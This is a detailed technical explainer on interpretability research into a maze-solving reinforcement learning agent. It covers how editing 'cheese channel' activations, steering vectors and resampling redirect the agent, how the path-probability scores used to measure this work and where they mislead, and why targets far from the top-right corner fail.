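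*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found a further advantage in identifying channels directly. Interventions based on earlier probes of the Sokoban network affected the agent less than interventions on the channels that hold its intended path, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with that path. Both Sokoban studies lend some support to Mini and colleagues' method of selecting channels by visual inspection, but they don't show whether the inspection found all the relevant channels in the maze network.

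The closest comparison comes from Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, set out to extend the work on cheese channels to an agent with several targets. Some channels in the first convolutional layer specialised in detecting one kind of object. When the researcher placed different objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels in the later convolutional layers responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Over an episode, the average activations for different objects rose and fell almost together, with correlations averaging 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next.

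The researcher also trained five sparse autoencoders on each of the two layers, each with four times as many features as its layer had channels. The features followed the same pattern as the channels, and changing a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value chosen. Most of these redirections needed values well outside the normal range, so they are better evidence of what the network's weights allow than of how it usually operates.

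The Heist result raises the question of whether the "cheese channels" respond to cheese specifically or to any target. Maze has only one object to collect, so both kinds of channel would look the same there, and no experiment on the eleven channels distinguishes between these possibilities. But the Heist network is much smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and most of the Heist results come from one snapshot of its training, so it may have learned a different method.

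It also used negative activations in a way that a search for bright patches could overlook. Strongly negative regions marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. When the researcher set those activations to zero in all but one arm of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. In the cheese channels, by contrast, the negative values seem to matter little. Resampling replaced them along with the positive patch, but this often had barely any visible effect when the cheese was in the same place. They could still influence the mouse, because the next residual block adds its input, including negative values, to the output it passes to the third IMPALA block.

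## Moving the target by editing activations

The simplest edit changes one of the 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the cheese channels. Because the positive patch in channel 55 moves with the cheese, Turner guessed that a positive number in a different place would draw the mouse there, and it often did. In the same layer, Mini and colleagues later edited more channels, copied in activations from other mazes, and shifted all the activations at once.

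### Writing in a target by hand

Let $A_{k,r,c}$ be the activation in channel $k$, row $r$ and column $c$ of that layer. The edit sets

$$A'_{55,r,c}=5.5$$

at the row and column that correspond to the target square, and leaves the other 32,767 activations as they were. Each move of the mouse then takes four steps.

1. Run the network on the current picture as far as this layer.
2. Overwrite the one activation.
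3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and draw a move from the probabilities they produce.
4. Move the mouse, take the new picture and begin again.

The row and column depend only on the target, so the number goes in the same place at every step, wherever the mouse is. The episode ends only when the mouse reaches real cheese, so it continues after the mouse reaches the target.

Real cheese usually produces values of about 0.6 in channel 55, so 5.5 is about nine times the normal strength. The researchers tuned the value by hand on one maze, seed 0, and found that one well above normal worked better, but they did not explain why. A single edited value may have to be large because it substitutes for a whole patch of activations in each of eleven channels. The values they chose when editing more channels fit this explanation.

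| Channels edited | Activations changed | Value at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | 7 | 2.3 |
| All eleven cheese channels | 11 | 1.0 |

In the last two versions, every edited channel gets the same value at the same row and column. Editing all eleven channels steers the mouse slightly better than editing channel 55 alone. Editing only channel 88 has much the same effect as editing only channel 55.

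The mouse usually kept walking sensibly towards one place or another after channel 55 was edited. This was not obvious in advance, because the edited channel has its highest value at the target while the other ten channels still mark the real cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that if the network had used the cheese's location to work out where the top right of the maze was, for example, these conflicting locations could have seriously damaged its ability to find its way.

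The researchers also tried replacing the whole of channel 55. They set the target activation to 5.6 and the other 255 to −0.2, roughly the channel's normal value away from cheese. This redirected the mouse about as well as the single-number edit, so the edit evidently doesn't rely on whatever else channel 55 contains. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement erased the real peak.

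### Matching squares to activations

Each activation covers $25/16=1.5625$ squares of the game grid per side, and Mini and colleagues convert between squares and activations by linear scaling. Suppose $x$ and $y$ number the squares from 0 to 24, starting at the bottom left. The activation that contains the centre of a square is then

$$c=\left\lfloor \frac{16\,(x+\tfrac12)}{25}\right\rfloor,\qquad r=\left\lfloor \frac{16\,(24-y+\tfrac12)}{25}\right\rfloor,$$

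where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula for $r$ counts from the top because image rows normally run that way. A different rounding rule would move some targets by one activation.

The coordinates must include the padding around smaller mazes. A 13×13 maze sits in the middle of the game grid with six squares of wall on every side, so its top-right square is at $x=y=18$ and the edit belongs in column 11, row 4. Ignoring the padding would give $x=y=12$, and the edit would send the mouse to the centre of the maze.

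The 25 columns of squares map onto 16 columns of activations, so nine activation columns cover two columns of squares each and seven cover one. The same goes for rows. Of the 256 activations in a channel, 81 therefore cover a 2×2 block of squares, 126 cover a pair and 49 cover a single square. If two target squares share an activation, the edits for them are identical, and no choice of strength will make the mouse prefer one to the other.

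This matters less than one might expect, because a wall never separates two targets that share an activation. Walls and corridors in these mazes are both one square wide, and the cells that the maze generator connects lie on every second row and column. A 2×2 block inside the maze therefore contains one cell, one square that is always wall, and two squares that are each either wall or a passage out of that cell, so the open squares in a block are never more than two steps apart.

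Neighbouring corridors are a bigger problem. Parallel corridors can be only two squares apart, or 1.28 activation positions, so an edit aimed at one is right next to the position for the other, which may be dozens of steps away through the maze. The third IMPALA block then shrinks the grid to 8×8, where each position is about three squares across. Later layers can still distinguish the two corridors if different channels respond to different parts of the patch of activations that cheese produces. Editing a single activation doesn't reproduce that patch, so it may specify the target less precisely than real cheese would.

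### Whether the real cheese was still there

In their illustrated examples of the single-number edit, Mini and colleagues left the cheese in the maze. The cheese in the picture, the ten channels that still tracked the cheese, and the usual pull towards the top right could therefore still draw the mouse away from the target. In three of the four examples, the mouse went to the target instead of the cheese.

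When they measured the edits over 100 mazes, however, they removed the cheese to reduce variance, so the hand-made target competed only with the top right. The results show how well an edit can create a destination, but not how reliably it overrides a real one. The network was also never trained on mazes without cheese.

In the other edits described below, the cheese stayed in the maze while the mouse moved. Some of them also require a second picture with the cheese removed or in a different place, but only to compute the numbers used in the edit.

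### Copying activations from another maze

The second way to move the target is to use a pattern that the network itself produces. The researchers reuse the resampling procedure from their test of the cheese channels, choosing a source maze with cheese where they want the target. At every step, they overwrite the eleven channels with the values recorded from that maze, replacing $11\times256=2{,}816$ activations.

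Copying has two advantages over writing in a number. The copied activations have the size and shape that real cheese produces, so the edit doesn't need a value far above normal. Copying also removes the real cheese's location from all eleven channels, whereas the hand-made edit leaves it in place. However, it also copies anything else these channels carry about the source maze. The remaining 117 channels still come from the original picture, with the cheese in its real location.

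Copying had different results in two mazes from the researchers' online account. In seed 60, they copied only channels 42, 55, 77 and 88, and the arrows in the vector field plot turned away from the real cheese and towards the cheese's location in the source maze. In seed 0, they copied all eleven channels. The mouse also abandoned the real cheese, but it headed for the top right instead of the copied location.

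The average change in move probabilities doesn't show whether an edit redirected the mouse or only stopped it from heading for the cheese. Mini and colleagues report a change of 1.0% in seed 60, where the mouse was redirected, and 1.3% in seed 0, where it wasn't. When the source maze had cheese in the same place as the original, the changes were only 0.3% and 0.2%. The effects of both edits therefore depended on where the cheese was in the source maze, but only seed 60 is good evidence that copying activations can attract the mouse to a new place.

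The original work also uses the word "patching", which usually means copying activations from one run into another. The online account first used it for all of these edits, but the researchers later replaced it with "modification" because many of the edits add or subtract numbers instead of copying activations.

### Subtracting the cheese

The remaining edits change all 32,768 activations in the layer and don't require anyone to pick out channels. The first is the subtraction that originally led the researchers to this layer. They call the difference between the activations with and without cheese a cheese vector, and compute it with the mouse on its starting square $s_0$:

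$$v_{\rm cheese}=A(m,x,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0),$$

where $m$ is the layout of the maze, $x$ is the cheese's location and $\varnothing$ means no cheese. At every later step, with the mouse on square $s$, they replace the activations with

$$A'(m,x,s)=A(m,x,s)+\alpha\,v_{\rm cheese}.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha=+1$ adds it. The vector stays the same throughout the episode, so computing it takes only two runs of the network.

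In 100 mazes, subtraction lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of turning towards the top right rose substantially, while the probability of other moves, such as standing still, barely changed. The probability of turning towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

On the starting square this result is trivial, because subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Turner correctly argues in *Maze-solving agents* that the edit is not trivial elsewhere, since the mouse has moved and the subtraction no longer cancels the cheese's effect exactly. It should often come close, though, because activations at this layer depend on a limited part of the picture. If that part contains the cheese but neither the mouse's current square nor its starting square, the cheese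 contributes the same amount as it did to the vector, and subtraction removes it exactly. If the part contains no cheese, there is nothing to remove. The result can therefore differ from hiding the cheese only at positions influenced by both the cheese and the mouse's current or starting square.

The examples fit this reasoning. Subtracting the vector produced almost the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture in seed 12, a 23×23 maze, and in seed 0. The moves differed in seed 7, a 5×5 maze so small that the mouse is always close to the cheese. Three mazes are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the edit mostly hides the cheese and that its success shows little beyond that.

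Other tests also suggest that the vector removes cheese from a particular location rather than weakening a general desire for it. The vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese was elsewhere. But it did make the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls and cheese in the same position. Vectors often transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position in each direction, a distance of little more than one activation. Random numbers of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent but didn't selectively stop it from pursuing cheese.

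Adding the vector did almost nothing. If it represented a general motivation to get cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain place, and that adding it again has no effect if the later layers already receive that information. Subtracting the vector reduces the cheese signal from its normal level to about zero, while adding it roughly doubles the signal. The result makes sense if the network's response levels off around the normal signal strength.

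Part of the asymmetry could be a ceiling effect, since a median of 0.81 leaves little room for an increase in many mazes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse often ignores the cheese, and adding the vector didn't help in mazes where it did. The asymmetry also doesn't hold for every network. Adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0 for a network that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares.

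Among the fourteen other networks from the Langosco experiment, subtraction also worked in essentially all that ever go out of their way for cheese. Turner had given an 80% chance that it would visibly work in at least seven of the fourteen. The network trained with cheese always in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress. The 2×2 network rarely does, so its result is ambiguous.

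Whether subtraction works depends on the layer. Turner chose this one by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one with interesting results. He later recalled, without rechecking, that it was the only layer that gave good results. This informal comparison is evidence that not just any earlier layer would work.

### Adding a path to the top right

The second whole-layer edit uses Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when it can reach a higher point there. To build a top-right vector, Turner altered the walls of a maze to open such a path, then took

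$$v_{\rm top\text{-}right}=A(m',x,s_0)-A(m,x,s_0),$$

where $m'$ is the altered layout and $m$ the original. The mouse is on its starting square in both pictures, and the cheese stays where it was. The new corner has to be reachable, because an isolated open square there doesn't work.

The formula in the paper's main text could mislead anyone reproducing this edit. It subtracts the altered maze's activations from the original's and also leaves the cheese out of the altered maze. Taken literally, it gives roughly the cheese vector minus the top-right vector, and adding that should not draw the mouse to the corner. The paper's appendix and Turner's account both subtract the original maze's activations from the altered maze's, which fits the reported results.

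In the same kind of test on 100 decision squares, adding the vector once at every step increased the probability that the mouse would head for the top right. In seed 0, the unedited mouse settles well below the top-right corner. With the vector added, it goes all the way there, even though the actual maze has no new path. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and there was none in seed 1, a 3×3 maze.

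The vector also works in mazes other than the one it came from, but not always as intended. The vector from seed 0 took the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28 the mouse fell slightly short, and the influence looked more like "go up and then right". The vector from the tiny seed 1 maze drew the mouse to the middle of the much larger seed 60 maze. Padding could explain this, because it puts a 3×3 maze in the centre of the game grid, with the maze's top-right corner almost in the middle of the picture. If the vector marks a place in the picture, it should draw the mouse to the middle of seed 60.

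Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why. Readers of his account proposed that the vector changes what the network perceives, not what it values. One of them imagined an agent that likes cheese and also likes to get as far up and to the right as possible. Adding the vector would make the agent see a path to the extreme corner, and it would head there without any change in its preferences. Subtracting the vector would do nothing, because the agent didn't see such a path to begin with.

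This explanation resembles Grietzer's account of the cheese vector, in that the edit works only when it changes whether something appears to be present. If the explanation is right, subtracting a suitable top-right vector should weaken the mouse's attraction to the extreme corner in a maze that already has a path there. Turner's examples of failed subtraction, in seeds 0 and 2, don't test this.

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector together made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner, and the effects looked roughly additive. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. Turner also thought that subtracting the cheese vector might improve the hand-made edit, though he hadn't measured it. This seems plausible when the maze contains real cheese, because the subtraction would remove the main thing drawing the mouse away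 from the target.

### How strength matters

A stronger edit doesn't simply have a stronger effect. Turner added different multiples of the top-right vector in seed 0, with these results.

| Multiple of the vector | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | More likely to go up in the right-most column, little change elsewhere |
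| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left throughout the maze |

Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 made a clear difference, but going from 1 to 5 changed little. Turner considered the behaviour still roughly reasonable at 10. At 20 the edit no longer did what he intended, and the mouse tended to move away from the corner. For the cheese vector, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ other than −1 but saw no appreciable improvement. Full subtraction may be too strong for some of the other networks. In the one trained with cheese in the top-right 14×14 squares, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese, and Turner suggested that a smaller multiple might work better.

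In the agent trained on Heist, the Procgen game with several keys and a gem, the strength of an edit determined which object the agent went for. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an even cruder intervention, which added the same constant to every activation in a layer. The test maze had no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. Without an edit, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. It could still navigate in both cases. In an earlier layer, adding only 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time.

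The researcher's explanation is that activations in this network rise as the agent collects objects, so adding a constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the agent should be looking for the next key. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant would favour the red key, and the researcher found it hard to predict which values would select which object. In Heist, steering towards or away from particular objects in the style of Mini and colleagues was much less effective than adding a constant.

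The Heist results are a reason for caution about the 5.5 in channel 55. Even if the mouse reaches the target, the later layers may not respond to that value as they would to a much stronger version of the 0.6 that real cheese produces. Copied activations largely avoid this problem because each channel has values that it produces in ordinary mazes. The redirected mouse in seed 60 is therefore stronger evidence than a single example of the hand-made edit, although the hand-made edit gives more control over where the mouse goes.

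## How often the edits worked, and in which parts of the maze

To measure how widely the edits work, Mini and colleagues tried to send the mouse to every open square in the mazes generated by the game's first 100 seeds. Most of the targets are in large mazes. A maze with $k$ cells on each side has $2k^2-1$ open squares, made up of $k^2$ cells and $k^2-1$ passages between them. A 3×3 maze ($k=2$) therefore has 7 open squares, a 13×13 maze ($k=7$) has 97, and a 25×25 maze ($k=13$) has 337.

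For each target, the researchers compared five conditions:

- the unedited network, with no cheese in the maze
- channel 55 edited to mark the target, with no cheese
- the seven "effective" channels edited, with no cheese
- all eleven cheese channels edited, with no cheese
- the unedited network, with real cheese on the target

An edit's success rate at a square can be compared with two baselines. The first is how likely the mouse is to go there in the unedited network, because an edit can score well just because the mouse usually goes that way. The second is how likely the mouse is to go there when the real cheese is moved to that square, because an edit can score badly at a square the mouse wouldn't visit even for cheese.

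### Scoring a route

Only one route without backtracking leads from the starting square $s_0$ to a target $s_t$. Let $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t$ be the squares along it and $a_i$ the correct move from $s_i$. Mini and colleagues score a policy $\pi$ by its normalized path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct moves:

$$P_{\rm path}(s_t\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

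If the target is the starting square itself, the score is the probability of standing still. The score can be computed without running an episode, by placing the mouse on each square of the route, running the network with the edit in place, and recording the probability of the correct move.

Taking the root stops long routes from scoring badly just because they are long. A policy that gives every correct move a probability of 0.95 scores 0.95 on both a 5-move route and a 50-move route, though it is much less likely to complete the longer one without a mistake. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy*, which announced these results, describes the score as roughly measuring how likely a policy is to visit a part of the maze.

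It is a rough measure indeed, because a geometric mean can hide a single bad turn. Suppose a route has 20 moves, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99. The remaining move is at a fork, where the policy turns towards the target with a probability of only 0.05. Then

$$0.99^{19}\times0.05\approx0.041,\qquad 0.041^{1/20}\approx0.85.$$

The mouse has only about a 4% chance of walking straight to the target, even though the score of 0.85 looks like a success. The longer the route, the less an unlikely move at the fork lowers the score. In the following table, every move except the one at the fork has a probability of 0.99.

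| Moves in the route | Normalized path probability | Chance of making every move correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| 40 | 0.92 | 3.4% |

Neither number measures how often the mouse eventually reaches the target, since it can hesitate, or take a wrong turn and come back. In the 20-move example, the score of 0.85 is consistent with very different arrival rates. If the mouse stands still whenever it doesn't make the correct move, it will wait at the fork for about 20 steps on average and then carry on, so it will almost certainly reach the target within the 500 steps of an episode. If the other 95% of the probability at the fork instead sends the mouse towards the top-right corner, and it never comes back, it will arrive only 5% of the time.

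The arrival rate could be computed exactly from the same kind of data. With a fixed edit, the policy depends only on the square the mouse is on. Let $g$ be the target, $\pi'$ the edited policy, and $s_a$ the square the mouse is on after taking action $a$ from $s$. The probability $h_k(s)$ of reaching the target within $k$ steps is 1 when $s=g$. For every other square, $h_0(s)=0$ and

$$h_{k+1}(s)=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,h_k(s_a).$$

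The arrival rate is $h_{500}(s_0)$. Computing it requires running the network once for every open square, including those off the route, because the mouse may wander there.

Mini and colleagues report no measurements of how often the mouse reached its target under any of the edits. Their scores show which edits and regions of the maze did better than others, but finding the arrival rate would require counts from whole episodes.

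### Average results

Mini and colleagues report numerical averages only for 13×13 mazes. Averaged over all open squares in those mazes, editing channel 55 scored 0.647 and editing all eleven channels scored 0.695. There are twelve possible maze sizes, so a sample of 100 should contain only about eight mazes of each. The routes to different squares in the same maze also overlap heavily, so a few unusual mazes could shift these averages noticeably.

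The figure of 0.695 is an average score across squares, not the share of targets the mouse could reach, and we can't work out that share from the average alone. The average would be 0.70 if the edit worked perfectly for 70% of squares and scored zero for the rest. It would also be 0.70 if every square scored 0.70, but then the mouse would have less than a 0.1% chance of walking a 20-move route without a mistake. The heatmaps, which colour each square by its score, show large differences between parts of the maze, so the real results are less uniform than in the second case.

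The comparison between edits is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the researchers tested the edits on the same mazes and targets. Editing all eleven channels scored best on average, followed by editing the seven effective channels. Editing channel 55 alone scored lowest, even though that edit used the largest single value. The four channels left out of the seven-channel edit apparently help a little when edited along with the others. This conclusion is tentative, because the researchers describe optimizing the strength of the one-channel and eleven-channel edits but don't mention doing so for the seven-channel edit.

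Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues show the scores for real cheese and for the unedited network only as heatmaps. They don't give averages, which would show how much of the effect of moving the cheese the edits reproduced. For example, if the unedited network averaged 0.60 in 13×13 mazes and real cheese averaged 0.70, the eleven-channel edit would have produced nearly all of the improvement that real cheese did. If the averages were 0.40 and 0.95, it would have produced only a little over half.

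Real cheese is an imperfect standard for judging the edits. The unedited mouse often fails to find cheese in the bottom-right corner, so an edit that exactly reproduced the signal from cheese there would often fail too. An edit could also, in principle, do better than real cheese, because the researchers can set activations well above their normal values.

All three edits became less effective on average as mazes got larger. The team had earlier formed a different impression from examples it posted of the eleven-channel edit in three randomly generated mazes, which it had not selected for impressive results. Retargeting failed completely in one maze, and a larger maze seemed to allow more of it than the others. The later averages suggest that this larger maze was an exception.

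The decline with size is more convincing because the scoring method would otherwise tend to raise scores in larger mazes. If large mazes had the same number of moves that the edited policy was unlikely to make, their longer routes would dilute those moves and raise the scores. Routes in large mazes must therefore contain more of these unlikely moves, or even less likely ones. One reason is that large mazes have more squares far from the mouse's usual path, where the edits work worst.

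### Results by region

Mini and colleagues measured how many steps each square is from the top-right path, the route from the starting square to the top-right corner. For the seven-channel edit, they averaged the scores of all squares at the same distance, across all 100 mazes. The average was about 0.9 on the path, fell below 0.3 at 25 steps, and levelled off around 0.2 for distances up to 50. Only large mazes have squares that far from the path, so the averages at long distances come from less data and fluctuate more.

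The 0.9 on the path is not very impressive, because an unedited mouse already tends to walk along most of this route and the score doesn't require it to stop at the target. If the target is halfway along the path, a mouse that walks over it on the way to the corner scores as well as one that stops there. Standing still counts as success only when the target is the starting square.

The top-right corner is also on the path, so this plot combines it with squares right next to the start. The only evidence for the upper right as a region is the team's description of its early experiments, in which editing channel 55 worked reliably for targets there and less reliably elsewhere. In most mazes, reaching the upper right could be the mouse's usual behaviour rather than an effect of the edit. Seed 0 is more informative because its unedited mouse settles well below the top-right corner. The edit worked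 reliably throughout the top half of that maze, which suggests the edit can draw the mouse farther up than it would normally go. It worked less well in the bottom half. The researchers thought other mazes followed the same pattern, but they had not yet measured this.

The edits made the largest relative difference on squares close to the top-right path. Distant squares have low scores even without an edit, so Mini and colleagues divided the edited score by the unedited score. The average ratio peaked at about 5 near the path and then declined with distance, but stayed above 1 throughout.

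Part of this decline may come from the scoring method. Suppose an edit raises the probability of one crucial turn from 0.01 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. This multiplies the score by 9.5 on a 2-move route but by only 1.12 on a 40-move route, even though the chance of walking straight to the target becomes 90 times greater in both cases. Targets far from the path have long routes, so the same improvement at a fork produces a smaller ratio. A few targets close to the start could also account for much of the peak.

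The ratios don't fully support Mini and colleagues' conclusion that retargeting raises the probability of reaching a square no matter how far it is from the path. The ratios are averages, so they don't show that every square benefited, and they measure the probability of making the correct moves, not of arriving. A relative improvement can also be of no practical use. A mouse that chose evenly between the four moves and standing still would score 0.2 on any route, so an average of about 0.2 means the edited mouse is hardly following the route. A target 25 steps off the path is at least 25 moves from the start, and with a score of 0.3, the chance of walking a 25-move route without a mistake is about one in ten trillion.

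Individual mazes showed the same pattern. Mini and colleagues applied the channel 55 edits from their four main illustrations to fifteen mazes of the same size. For targets far from the top-right path, the mouse often went to the top right instead. In some of these mazes, the most likely path did not change. Resampling, which doesn't depend on a hand-picked value, had the same weakness.

The only published estimate of how often an edited mouse would reach its target is one researcher's guess. Replying to a reader's question about the largest mazes, the researcher estimated that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time, but added that nobody had run the statistics. If the difference is real, distance from the mouse's usual path to the top right can't fully explain it. The maze generator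 treats up and right alike, so the two corners should be equally far from that path on average.

The 14% should also be compared with the success rate for real cheese. The unedited mouse rarely reaches real cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25×25 maze, so if the guess is even roughly correct, the edit may do no worse there than real cheese.

### Why distant targets fail

The steady fall in scores doesn't by itself show that an edit has less influence on the mouse far from the top-right path. Suppose an edited mouse makes the correct move with a probability of 0.95 on every square of the path and 0.3 on every square off it. If a share $f$ of the moves to a target start off the path, its score is

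$$0.95^{\,1-f}\times0.3^{\,f}.$$

The score is 0.85 when a tenth of the moves are off the path, 0.53 when half are, and 0.34 when nine tenths are. It falls with distance even though the edit works equally well on every square off the path. The remaining question is why the edited mouse so often makes the wrong move once its route leaves the path.

When an edit fails, the mouse tends to go to the top right, so its usual attraction to that area is the most obvious explanation. The attraction remains strong without cheese, so an edit aimed at the bottom right still has to overcome it. In one maze without cheese, Trim and Grayston found that a network from the Langosco experiment moved the mouse up with a probability of more than 80%. To check whether it simply preferred going up, they used a maze where the mouse could go either up or left, and the step left brought it closer to the top right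 along the route. It went left with a probability of 96%.

When *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* set a "go up" channel in the last convolutional layer to zero, the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner more often, which is causal evidence that this kind of competition matters. Of the 1,000 mazes, the mouse found the cheese only with the channel set to zero in 15.7%, and only with the channel intact in 3.5%. Random moves alone should change results about equally often in each direction.

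However, the mouse failed either way in 42.2% of the mazes. Other channels also carry signals towards the top right, so removing just one does not fully test the explanation. The experiment also used real cheese, so combining the same intervention with an edit to the cheese channels would show more directly whether the top-right signals make the edits fail. Making the edits stronger is unlikely to be enough, since the researchers had already adjusted the strengths of the one-channel and eleven-channel edits to get better results.

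Each activation covers more than one square, so an edit aimed at one corridor may draw the mouse into the next. This could explain some misses, but it doesn't explain the regional pattern well, because an activation covers as much of the maze in the bottom right as in the top right. If this coarseness were the main problem, failures should be scattered across the maze wherever corridors run close together.

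The 117 channels outside the edited set may also carry information about the cheese. The 100-maze experiment had no cheese in the mazes, so these channels could not have drawn the mouse to it. But they would have lacked the signals that real cheese at the target would have produced. This fits the finding that editing more channels worked better and moving the cheese worked best.

In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a study of an agent in Heist, the researcher looked for a small set of channels whose activations could be set to zero in any chosen region to keep the agent out of it. The smallest set that always worked had 13 of the layer's 32 channels, and leaving out a single channel could lower the success rate by as much as 25%. In the maze network, leaving channels out of the edits could similarly weaken them. That would explain why edits score lower than real cheese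 overall, but not why both do worse far from the corner, unless the missing channels matter more there.

The network may also have learned to respond to cheese signals mainly in the places where cheese appeared during training. One of the researchers used 10,000 mazes with decision squares to plot how often the unedited mouse found cheese at different positions relative to the top-right corner. The mouse always succeeded within the 5×5 training region, and its success rate fell with distance outside that region, though not linearly. The edits depend on the same later layers, so they should also work less well farther from the training region.

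During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. The game centres small mazes in the 25×25 grid, so this region's position in the grid depended on the size of the maze. If we number columns and rows from 0 at the bottom left, the region covered columns and rows 20 to 24 in a 25×25 maze, 14 to 18 in a 13×13 maze, and 10 to 14 in a 5×5 maze. Across all sizes, cheese could appear on at most 115 of the 625 squares, in a diagonal band from the middle of the grid to its top-right corner. It never appeared in the bottom ten rows or the ten left-most columns.

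The cheese channels can mark cheese anywhere in the picture, but the fully connected layer near the end of the network has separate weights for each position, and it wasn't trained to respond to a cheese signal from the lower right. This explanation would also fit the localized effect of channel 42, if the area that channel influences includes the top-right corner, as the researchers thought possible. But the mouse found real cheese in the bottom-right corner of many 15×15 mazes, so the lack of training can't always prevent it from reaching cheese there.

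Trim and Grayston provide slight evidence that distant cheese has little influence even when the mouse has already reached the corner. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The total probability of moving left, the first step on the direct route to the cheese, was less than 10%, while the probability of moving down, which also led out of the corner, was about 51%. They tested only one maze and may not have used the same network as Mini and colleagues.

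Training had a similar effect on which targets were easy to select in Heist. Adding a constant to the last convolutional layer redirected the agent to the green key much more reliably than to the red one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* attributes this to training, in which the red key was always the last key. Edits to that layer got the agent to take the gem first only 3% of the time, but the same kind of edit to the first convolutional layer worked 50% of the time. The learned order was therefore easier to override early in the network. Mini and colleagues measured retargeting only at the layer with the eleven channels, so it is unknown whether distant squares in Maze would also be easier to target from an earlier layer.

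Competition from the top right and unfamiliar target positions seem the best explanations for the regional pattern, while missing channels and the crudeness of the edits better explain the gap between edits and real cheese. The first two are hard to separate because rewarding the mouse only in the top right both made it go there and gave it no practice at responding to cheese elsewhere. The other networks from the Langosco experiment offer a partial test. Those trained with larger cheese regions did better in fully random mazes, so edits should also work farther from the top-right path in them. Mini and colleagues' retargeting scores cover only the network trained with the 5×5 region. Repeating the heatmaps on the network trained with a 15×15 region would show whether wider training extends the area in which edits work. If it did, recording which moves the network favours without cheese would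 help show whether the attraction to the top right had weakened or the response to distant targets had improved.

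## Corridors, forks and dead ends on the way to the new square

Only one route leads to any square, so an edited mouse that reaches its target must have taken the correct branch at every fork or turned back after a wrong one. It may have chosen branches by using the layout of the walls, or by taking whichever branch looked closer to the target. The two methods often produce the same moves, so to tell them apart we have to look for squares where the moves differ.

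### What a route demands

A mouse on its way to a target has to follow corridors, choose at forks and get out of any dead ends it enters.

Following a corridor takes the least information. A passage between two cells of the maze has exactly two exits, on opposite sides, so the policy only has to choose between continuing and turning back. The open squares next to the mouse show which moves are possible, and a convolutional layer can detect that pattern anywhere in the picture.

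Forks occur only at the cells. The squares next to a fork show which branches are open but not which one leads to the target, because that can depend on a single wall far away.

Dead ends are hard to leave because the network has no memory. A mouse at the end of one has only one open move, so it will eventually step back. But on the next square the network receives the same image as it did on the way in, so it gives the same move probabilities. The mouse gets out reliably only if the policy favours the outward move on every square of the dead end.

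Suppose instead that the policy moves inwards with probability 0.8 and outwards with probability 0.2, and that on the last square the 0.8 goes on bumping into walls. Number the squares from 1 at the entrance to $n$ at the end, and let $d_k$ be the average number of steps the mouse needs to get from square $k$ to the one before it. Then

$$d_n=\frac{1}{0.2}=5,\qquad d_k=1+0.8\,(d_{k+1}+d_k)=5+4\,d_{k+1}.$$

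Leaving a two-square dead end takes $5+25=30$ steps on average, and leaving a four-square one takes $5+25+105+425=560$. An episode lasts 500 steps, so one wrong turn can decide where the mouse ends up.

### Reading a vector field plot

A vector field plot uses arrows to show the policy's preference on every open square at once. In Turner's example, the policy gives a probability of 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to standing still. The arrow's horizontal part is $0.7-0.1=0.6$ and its vertical part is $0.03-0.07=-0.04$, so it points almost directly to the right.

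An arrow's two components can't preserve all the information in the policy's five action probabilities. This matters little in a corridor, but it can make a fork hard to read. For example, if the policy is split evenly between up and right, the arrow points diagonally into a wall. We need the separate probabilities to interpret a close choice at a fork.

The researchers often show three plots side by side: the unedited policy, the edited policy, and the difference between them in green. A long green arrow doesn't necessarily mean a new route. If an edit lowers the probability of the usual branch from 0.95 to 0.6, the green arrow is long, but the mouse still usually takes that branch.

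Following the most likely move from each square until the mouse stops making progress shows where it is likely to end up. The mouse stops making progress where two arrows meet head-on or where an arrow points into a wall. If a plot has two of these stopping places, then somewhere between them the arrows on two neighbouring squares must point away from each other, forming a parting. In a maze without loops, the number of stopping places is always exactly one more than the number of partings. A policy that followed the route to a single target from every square would have one stopping place, at the target, and no partings. Plots for the unedited network typically have one stopping place at the cheese and another towards the top right.

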